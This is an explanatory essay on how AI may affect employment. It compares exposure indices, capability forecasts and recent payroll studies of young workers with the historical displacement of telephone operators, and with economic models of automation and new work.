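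The bureau converts each score to a percentile rank, the share of occupations that scored lower. It takes the median rank from the theoretical sources and the median from the usage records, then uses a clustering algorithm to sort all 831 occupations into four groups. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that 206 of them, about a quarter, are in the "very high" exposure group.

The categories depend on ranks, so they can't show how far AI has advanced overall. If every occupation's score doubled, the ranks would stay the same. The theoretical scores also describe AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. The usage records are newer, but they don't identify the user's occupation, so a tenant asking about a lease could raise lawyers' measured exposure.

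How much exposure to AI reduces employment also depends on adoption and demand. If exposed tasks take up 40 percent of a worker's time and AI halves the time they take, labor per unit falls by 20 percent. Employment falls by 20 percent only if every employer adopts the AI and demand for the work stays the same. The bureau states that its categories are not a forecast of employment. It places both customer service representatives and web developers in the highest group, yet it expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5 percent by 2035 and the number of web developers to grow by nearly 4 percent.

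The scores also treat an occupation's tasks as independent, although replacing one task can require reorganizing many others, as it did with telephone switching. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, a November 2026 article in Chicago Booth Review, predicts that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

Telephone operators would have scored very high on exposure in 1892, when the first automatic exchange opened, yet their number kept growing for decades.

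### Trends in what AI can do

Other forecasters extend the trend in AI's abilities. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is unusually close to paid work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had reached 41.3 percent.

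A forecaster can draw many curves through two points. If the score keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it reaches 90 percent by about February 2027. If it follows an S-curve, it reaches 90 percent around September 2027, and if it follows a straight line, in early 2028. All three forecasts imply very fast progress, but constant percentage growth cannot continue for long because no score can exceed 100 percent.

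The effect on labor is harder to work out, because a client doesn't know in advance which projects the AI will get right. Suppose checking its work takes 10 percent of the labor of doing a project by hand, and people redo every failure from scratch. The labor needed per project, compared with doing everything by hand, is then

0.10 + (1 − success rate)

At a success rate of 2.5 percent, this comes to 1.075, so using AI would add 7.5 percent to the work. At 41.3 percent, it comes to 0.687, a saving of 31 percent. In this example, AI saves work only when it succeeds on more than a tenth of projects, and the savings then grow quickly. Adoption data from before that point would give no indication of the later savings.

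The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be able to take over AI research. Much of its work has used time horizons measured by METR, which tests AI models. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, from three years to one. Starting from a horizon of three hours, and counting 2,000 working hours in a year, reaching three years takes 11 doublings, or about five years at the old rate. Reaching one year takes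 9.4 doublings, or just over three years at the new one. (His own median dates were earlier, late 2029 and then mid-2028.)

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. They prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from it, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup, and estimate how often the remainder doubles. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and the remainder doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast as without AI in six months, three times as fast in a year and five times as fast in eighteen months.

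*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sharply shortened the group's forecasts in November 2026. The update relied mainly on a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which the group converts to a speedup of 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

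The group used several methods to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems than the best human researchers. Extending the trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line gave dates between July and the end of 2027. Extending staff-reported speedups exponentially gave mid-2028. The group's full model, in which automated research accelerates further progress, gave a median of February 2027 when fitted to the 1.7 figure. All the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

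The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on recent data from a single company. The methods also forecast what the leading AI companies' systems will be able to do. To predict how many accountants will have jobs in 2030, a forecaster would still have to estimate how quickly accounting firms will adopt the AI and how much more accounting people will buy when its price falls.

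The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections apply only if technology continues to progress at its historical pace. That assumption would be wrong if AI could do all white-collar work by 2028, so a forecast that AI will be able to do this doesn't contradict the bureau's projections.

### How capability forecasts have fared

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Some of the forecasts are Todd's own, and others come from surveys of experts and of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events).

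| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
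| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, so most of them missed by even more on the first two rows. The longest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected it to take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous questions. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

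These errors are not independent. Todd explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024 and that early in 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Anyone who expected progress to return to its older pace would have made forecasts that were too low on several measures at once.

Other forecasters did better, and some overestimated progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

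*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress overall than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It projected $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

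Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment by now, and Todd says they were right. People could therefore underestimate AI's capabilities and revenue while being correct about jobs. Capability is what a model can do in a test, while revenue is the amount sold times the price. If a firm pays $1 million for AI, the AI company's revenue is the same whether the firm saves $10 million in wages or uses the AI for work that nobody did before. Revenue can even fall while AI takes over more work, if its price drops fast enough.

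### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

A well-known forecast that AI would displace workers concerns radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and that there were already plenty of radiologists.

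Radiologists have not become scarce since then, and they are very well paid. Arizona State University's career guide *Radiologists* counts about 32,450 jobs and projects 34,120 in 2035, an increase of 5.2 percent, which is faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for all occupations. In its May 2023 survey, the bureau counted 31,960 jobs, with a standard error of 5.2 percent, or about 1,700 jobs. The two counts are therefore too close to show whether the number has grown lately, but they do rule out a collapse.

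Estimates of radiologists' pay vary with who is counted. The 2023 survey, which leaves out self-employed doctors, gives an average of $353,960. ASU gives a median of $411,574. AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth* reports that full-time radiologists in one survey averaged $571,000 in total pay for 2025, the third highest of any specialty. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, uses the same figure and describes demand as growing fast.

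Radiologists train for about nine years from the start of medical school, so Hinton's advice mattered most to students who would begin practicing around 2025. Those who chose radiology anyway entered a strong job market.

Hinton's remark was a forecast about what AI would be able to do, but it also assumed that hospitals would adopt the AI quickly and would not need many more scans. Demand for imaging seems strong. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short 600 imaging technologists, the people who operate the scanners. Radiologists do work besides reading images, such as minimally invasive procedures.

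Ten years of high employment among radiologists is strong evidence against Hinton's timetable, but much weaker evidence against the idea that AI will eventually replace them. The number of telephone operators was also still rising ten years after Bell installed its first dials.

### When cheaper work creates more work

The economist James Bessen has a general explanation of why an occupation can grow while machines do more of its work. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts from the same identity as the one for telephone operators, written as

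L = D(p) / A

L is the number of workers, A is output per worker, and D(p) is the amount people buy at price p. Labor per unit is 1/A. If wages stay the same and competition forces companies to pass on their savings, a 1 percent rise in output per worker lowers the price by about 1 percent. Sales then rise by ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore changes by about

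ε − 1 percent

When ε is greater than 1, each improvement in the machines creates jobs. When it is less than 1, each improvement eliminates them.

Bessen argues that the same product can go from the first situation to the second, because people have many uses for it and value some more than others. Suppose there are 100 possible uses for a yard of cloth, with values spread evenly from $0 to $10. At a price of $8, people buy cloth for the 20 uses worth more than that. If better looms cut the labor per yard and the price by 10 percent each, the price falls to $7.20 and people buy 28 yards. Sales rise 40 percent, so the mills need 26 percent more workers (1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26).

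Later, when the price has fallen to $2, people already buy 80 yards. Another 10 percent reduction brings the price to $1.80 and adds only 2 yards. Sales rise by 2.5 percent, and employment falls by about 8 percent. Employment falls because people now have most of the cloth they want, not because the technology has changed.

In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose almost thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed over three times as much labor. Bessen's estimates of elasticity for three industries fall in the way his model predicts:

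| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in broadwoven textiles and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel. Imports caused some of the later losses.

Bessen calls these elasticities very rough, and he estimated them after prices had fallen. A forecaster today would need to know how demand will respond to prices that no one has charged yet. The argument also depends on companies passing their savings on to customers. Telephone companies usually raised their rates when they switched an exchange to automatic equipment, so cheaper service can't explain why the number of operators kept growing in the 1920s.

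The argument fails completely if machines do all of the work, because then extra demand creates no jobs for people. Bessen thought this would be rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operators, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. He expected automation to stay mostly partial for the next ten or twenty years, because the AI of the time failed badly at many tasks that people perform. The rise in the *Remote Labor Index* makes that expectation less reliable than when he wrote. He did not extend his analysis beyond twenty years, because by then markets might be saturated and AI might be able to replace many more occupations completely.

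### Customer service representatives in 2035

Customer service representatives answer questions and handle complaints, mostly by telephone, email or chat. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* counts 2,666,000 jobs in 2025, with median pay of $44,770, and projects 2,524,100 in 2035. The bureau expects automated systems to handle more of the simple requests, while some companies keep their own staff for complicated ones.

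The identity for operators works here too, with customer contacts in place of calls:

representatives needed = contacts × labor per contact

The next table assumes that AI saves two-thirds of the labor on every contact where a company uses it, the same share the Bureau of Labor Statistics once estimated for dial telephones. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true one for AI. Only adoption and demand differ between the rows.

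| Assumptions for 2035 | Contacts (2025 = 1) | Labor per contact (2025 = 1) | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies use AI for 30% of contacts, and contacts grow 10% | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2,346,000 |
| Companies use AI for 90% of contacts, and contacts grow 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1,173,000 |
| Companies use AI for 90% of contacts, and contacts triple | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3,199,000 |

Faster adoption halves the number of jobs in the second row. The third row has the same technology and adoption as the second, but half a million more jobs than in 2025. If contacts grow by 10 percent, the bureau's projection implies that labor per contact will fall by only 14 percent. If AI saves two-thirds of the labor on each contact it is used for, that fall would mean companies were using AI for about a fifth of contacts in 2035.

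In Bessen's terms, the last two rows differ in the elasticity of demand. If labor were the only cost, each contact would become 60 percent cheaper. Contacts would then grow by 10 percent if the elasticity were about 0.1, and triple if it were about 1.2. Both values are within the range he found for cotton, steel and cars.

Tripling seems unlikely, though. Customers don't usually pay to contact a company, so when contacts cost less to handle, customers mainly get shorter waits or better help. They might ask more questions if someone always answered at once, but most people get in touch reluctantly, because something has gone wrong.

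Early savings may also fall short of two-thirds, because companies are likely to automate the easiest contacts first. If the easiest half of contacts takes up only a quarter of representatives' time, automating that half saves a quarter of the labor. Telephone operators similarly kept the long-distance calls and inquiries.

Recent figures suggest that the official projection could be too high. The bureau had projected that the number of representatives would fall by 162,700 between 2022 and 2032, from 2,982,900. By 2025 it had already fallen by 316,900, almost twice the loss projected for the whole decade. Changes in the survey may account for some of this, and the totals don't show how much of the rest AI caused. The latest projection still has the occupation shrinking by only about 0.5 percent a year, compared with 3.7 percent a year between 2022 and 2025.

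The bureau expects about 289,500 openings a year, or about 11 percent of the current workforce, even as the occupation shrinks, all to replace people who retire or change occupations. To reach the 1,173,000 jobs in the second row, employment would have to fall by about 8 percent a year. Companies could make these cuts without layoffs if the cuts were spread evenly and people kept leaving at the same rate, but they would replace only about one in four of those who left. Most of the loss would then fall on people looking for their first customer service job.

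## AI and employment so far, compared with the operators' record

### Fewer first jobs in exposed occupations

American payroll records already show fewer first jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) update their August 2025 study. They use records from ADP, a payroll processor, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sort occupations into five groups by the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, then count the workers of each age in each group.

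Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, the number of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. Total employment grew by 4 percent in the most exposed group and by 6 percent in the whole sample.

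The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. Young workers did not leave exposed jobs more often than before, and base pay hardly differed between exposed and other occupations. (Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which matter most in some of the exposed jobs.)

Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure with Anthropic's records of Claude use. Where such use was one standard deviation more common, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. This pattern is their best evidence that AI is responsible, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it. They still describe their results as early indicators, not estimates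 of what AI has caused.

European researchers find something similar. In Germany, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that employment is falling among people starting their careers in exposed occupations, while total employment is stable. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen most in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer people are also leaving their jobs, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms.

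### Interest rates, hiring cycles and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) makes the case that this did more harm to young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test it, along with other explanations, by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups for workers aged 22 to 25, in firms they could observe since 2018:

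| Differences taken into account | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies and banks. But the gap also kept widening after rates began to fall.

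Education matters much more. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt educated young workers, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. Or education may be the reason AI affects them, since language models are good at what people learn from textbooks. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 percent college graduates, which leaves few educated but unexposed workers for comparison.

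Part of the fall also reversed an earlier rise. From 2018–2019 to mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30 points. Young college graduates' advantage in finding work has also been shrinking since about 2000, according to research by Barış Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reported by Business Journal Daily.

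A general slowdown in hiring hurts anyone looking for work, whether or not AI can do the job. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) try to separate the effects of such a slowdown from those of AI. They study the chance that an unemployed person leaves unemployment in a given month, which fell between July 2023 and March 2026. A group's contribution to the fall depends on how much its chance fell and what share of the unemployed it makes up. For example, a group that makes up 10 percent of the unemployed contributes 1 percentage point if its chance falls by 10 points, while a group that makes up half contributes 2 if its chance falls by 4.

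The largest fall was among workers with stable job histories in exposed occupations. But they make up a small share of the unemployed, so they account for at most about a third of the total fall, while less exposed workers account for about half. The exposure scores in this study date from 2020, before chatbots, so some occupations may be in the wrong group. Kaymak (2026) reaches a compatible result in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find jobs, not because more are losing them.

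### Why some studies find nothing

Exposure scores don't show which employers use AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard measured use directly in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, customer support specialists, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

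A Danish study of chatbot adoption found no effect on earnings or hours, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI was falling in Denmark as well, but it fell no faster at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. If chatbots replaced young workers only where employers used them, this result would be strong evidence that AI did not cause the decline.

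Employers may also cut hiring before they adopt AI. Axios reported that one IT services firm told Federal Reserve officials it had "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead". If adopters and non-adopters both hire 10 percent fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work, a comparison between them would show no difference. The Danish records end in December 2024, and since then the American gap has widened and AI has become far more capable.

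Two studies that use other definitions of adoption do find a difference. AI World summarizes work by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. They found that adopters slowed their junior hiring sharply from early 2023. A firm that recruits AI specialists is probably reorganizing more than a workplace that encourages its staff to use a chatbot, but it may differ from other firms in many other ways.

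In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) reduce that problem by looking at foreign subsidiaries of companies that adopt AI, in a sample covering 41 countries. The junior share of employment falls at these subsidiaries, but mainly because the number of senior staff rises. For example, if a firm with 40 juniors and 60 seniors keeps all its staff and adds 20 seniors, its junior share falls from 40 to 33 percent.

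Studies of economy-wide totals are the most reassuring, but they are also the least able to detect effects. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release. Its first analysis, which its researchers described for Brookings, covered 33 months and found that the mix was broadly stable. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's update of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

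This is good evidence against mass displacement, but the end of an occupation could easily fail to show up in it. Telephone operators held 0.64 percent of American jobs in 1950, so if all of them had moved to other occupations, the occupational mix would have changed by only 0.64 percentage points. The gap among young workers in the ADP data would also barely show in a total for all ages. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10 percent of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups, so a gap of 21 points amounts to at most 1.2 percent of all workers in the sample.

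Results for new graduates depend on the outcome measured. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scores each college major's exposure to AI by the occupations its graduates usually enter. According to the Census Bureau's summary, employment soon after graduation falls by 5 percentage points for the most exposed graduates, and their earnings fall by 13 percent, partly because more of them work in lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees.

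Both can be right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 graduates miss out on the jobs they trained for. If 35 take worse-paid work, 10 return to school and 5 keep looking, the group's earnings fall while its unemployment rate rises by only about half a point. Orr and colleagues follow people wherever they go, which also explains why they find a loss of earnings when Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no change in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study compares pay within exposed jobs, so it leaves out people who never get one.

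### Using AI and replacing a task

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey of firms. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16 percent used it daily. The Census survey counts a small shop and a large bank as one business each, while Gallup's counts employees, who often use AI without any initiative from their employer. In Denmark, about 40 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to support chatbot use had still used chatbots on the job.

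Neither figure is comparable to the share of telephones with dials. On every dial telephone, a machine connected all the local calls that an operator used to connect, and it saved about two-thirds of the labor. When Bell had converted 32 percent of its telephones, it was therefore saving roughly 21 percent of the labor its operators would otherwise have done. For AI, the corresponding calculation needs three numbers:

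labor saved = share of workers at firms that use AI × share of their work done with AI × time saved on that work

Suppose the businesses that use AI employ half of all workers. If they use it for a tenth of their work and it cuts the time that work takes by 30 percent, the economy saves 1.5 percent of its labor. If they use it for 60 percent of their work and it cuts the time by two-thirds, the economy saves 20 percent, about as much as dial saved Bell in 1930. The businesses would give the Census Bureau the same answer in both cases.

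A French survey by Genre and Parpais (2026) comes closer, because it separates experimental, limited and intensive use. Two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees reported using generative AI in early 2026, but only 31 percent of those said it had already made them more productive. Many firms reported they could not find enough uses for it. Most used it in support functions, and on the whole they expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

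### Where the operators' record fits

Entry-level jobs are disappearing before total employment falls, as they did at the telephone companies. In the 1930s, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators for telephone companies fell by 61 percent, while the number of operators of all kinds fell by 5 percent.

The operators' record also shows how this evidence can mislead. During the 1930s, young women lost operators' jobs even in small towns, where dial was rare. A researcher in 1940 who compared operators with other occupations nationwide, as exposure studies do today, would have blamed dial for a decline that the Depression did much to cause. Feigenbaum and Gross could separate the two causes because they knew when each city switched to dial, but researchers have no such date for AI in most workplaces.

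So far, the evidence on older incumbents matches the operators' record less closely. A cutover pushed some operators out of work or into worse-paid occupations for at least ten years, and those over 25 lost the most jobs. The payroll data show no such losses among experienced workers in exposed occupations. For workers over 50, however, the estimated gap is −0.9 percentage points with a standard error of 2.9, so a fall of 6 points is still possible.

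Some warning signs are appearing among people who have already lost a job. Borovičková and Macaluso find that the chances of leaving unemployment have fallen most for workers with stable job histories in exposed occupations. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows claims for unemployment insurance, which show incumbents' losses better than a count of jobs does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees. But researchers measured the operators' losses up to ten years after a cutover, and ChatGPT has existed for only four years.

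Firms also need time to reorganize around AI, as the Bell System did around the dial. Humlum and Vestergaard find that 85 percent of chatbot users spend the time they save on other tasks in the same job. Adoption is highest where employers combine encouragement, training and their own chatbot. At such workplaces 93 percent of workers have used a chatbot, but only 19 percent report saving more than an hour a day. That pattern is consistent with AI fitting poorly with the rest of the work until the firm changes that work too.

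One important difference is that a single accountant can start using a chatbot right away, whereas Bell had to rebuild an exchange before it could give even one subscriber a dial. Because partial use of AI is cheap, it can spread quickly but save little labor for years. If firms then reorganize, the savings could come much faster than the adoption figures suggest.

Most of the evidence of new work concerns new tasks in existing jobs. At Danish workplaces where the employer did nothing to support chatbots, about 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use, compared with about 17 percent where the employer did support them. These tasks help people who already have a job, but the would-be operators needed someone else to hire them. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American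 workers in which about 6 percent said they had taken a job that did not exist before AI and about 3 percent said they had lost one because of it. The 3 percent is fewer than 40 people, and a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that AI was the reason.

Young workers may also be moving to employers outside the ADP sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps above 20 points in both, but in education, health and public administration the government survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed occupations. Changes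 in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey explain part of this difference. The rest might be young people finding office jobs in hospitals and schools that they could not find in banks, which would resemble what happened after a cutover.

Other evidence of movement is weak. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* finds no shift of young graduates into occupations outside their fields. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that recent graduates are slightly more likely to hold jobs that don't require a degree than they were three years ago, but less likely than after the Great Recession. These findings are compatible with the lower earnings that Orr and colleagues found, because graduates can take lower-paid jobs without leaving their fields, as when an accountant works for a charity instead of a bank.

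### Where it does not fit

Dial took over one task in an occupation that provided about 2 percent of young women's jobs in a typical city. In the ADP sample, 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. If AI caused the whole 21-point gap, it removed about 12 percent of this age group's jobs, several times the share that a cutover removed. That is an upper limit, because AI probably did not cause the whole gap and exposed jobs make up a larger share of the sample than of the country's jobs. But today's young workers could still need far more replacement jobs than the would-be operators did.

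The number of employers affected also matters. When a telephone exchange converted, the other employers in town were unaffected and could hire the women the telephone company no longer needed. With AI, banks, law firms and shops may all cut back at the same time. But thousands of employers will not all adopt AI at once. Some will reorganize badly or late, which spreads the losses over more years than a single company's decision would.

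Ordinary turnover can absorb job losses only if they come slowly enough. Shrinking an occupation by two-thirds over twenty years means cutting about 5 percent of its jobs each year, and in most occupations at least that share of workers leaves each year anyway. Doing it in five years means cutting 20 percent a year, which would require layoffs in any occupation that people treat as a career. Bell took 59 years to convert to automatic switching. Some forecasters expect AI that can do nearly all white-collar work before the end of the decade, though nobody knows how quickly firms would adopt it.

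AI also affects office work, where many would-be operators found jobs. But restaurants took in more of them than offices did, and chatbots can't serve food, so that alternative remains. Restaurant work paid much less than operating a switchboard, however, so a generation with only that alternative would keep its employment rate but lose much of its pay.

### Whether new work will appear again

Economists who expect new work to appear have a theory as well as a history. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine*, which Feigenbaum and Gross used to explain the operators' case, treats the economy as a range of tasks from N − 1 to N, in order of complexity. Machines do the tasks up to a threshold I, and people do the rest:

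people's share of tasks = N − I

Suppose N is 10 and I is 9.4, so people do 60 percent of the tasks. An invention such as the dial raises I to 9.5, and people's share falls to 50 percent. If employers then think of new and more complex tasks, such as taking notes for doctors, N rises to 10.1 and their share returns to 60 percent.

This should keep happening, even if nobody can name the future jobs, because cheaper labor gives employers less reason to automate the next task and more reason to create work for people. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor and colleagues, estimates that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. Autor also argues that AI could let people with less training do work that now requires experts. The Danish data offer some support. Chatbot users were more likely than others to change occupations, and the earnings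 of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but people who change occupations may be more ambitious to begin with.

The opposing argument is that new tasks went to people because the machines that replaced them could not do those tasks. A telephone switch could not take shorthand or do the work that operators moved to in doctors' offices. A sufficiently general AI would learn a new task about as soon as people did. In the model, I would then rise every time N did, and inventing new tasks would no longer restore people's share.

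In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how automation affects wages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can. In the model, wages can rise forever if there are always more complex tasks that machines cannot yet do, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. Wages can fall even earlier if automation spreads faster than the economy builds the machines and other capital that make the remaining workers productive.

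In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo assumes computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. People may still have jobs, but no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than it would cost to have AI do her work. If that cost is $30,000 a year and halves annually, her pay can't exceed $3,750 after three years. The cost need not fall that far, because computing power has other valuable uses that can keep its price up. But as computing power grows, so does the economy, and labor's share of total income shrinks toward zero.

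Restrepo's later work is less of a reversal than it looks. In the 2018 model, new tasks protect workers only if machines do not become too cheap relative to labor. If they do, machines eventually take over every task, and the later work is about what happens then.

AI's effect on employment may not simply grow as AI becomes more general. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* models an economy in which people need time to find jobs. In one outcome, firms adopt some AI, productivity more than triples, and employment eventually falls by 23 percent, with half of the decline occurring within five years. In another, AI improves without limit and employment hardly changes, because continuous growth makes firms want more workers. Small changes in the model's assumptions produce widely different results, so the 23 percent figure is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

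Fewer entry-level jobs in exposed occupations would fit either position, and so would stable total employment. These measurements would help to tell them apart:

| Measurement | If new work goes to people | If AI can do the new work too |
|---|---|---|
| Who does newly invented tasks | People, for years or decades | AI, almost from the start |
| Pay in exposed occupations | Can grow as AI gets cheaper | Cannot stay above the cost of AI doing the same work |
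| Labor's share of national income | Recovers after a fall | Keeps falling, even if most people have jobs |
| Where displaced workers go | Increasingly into new kinds of work | Into work AI cannot yet do, where competition lowers pay |

The first row is the most direct test, and researchers could begin it now. Humlum and Vestergaard have already recorded which new tasks Danish workers were doing in 2024, including checking AI's output. If a 2028 survey finds that people still do that work and that employers hire beginners for it, the economists who expect new work will have evidence from AI itself, not only from earlier machines. If AI does most of the checking by then, people will have had that work for only a few years, whereas medical stenographers kept theirs for decades.

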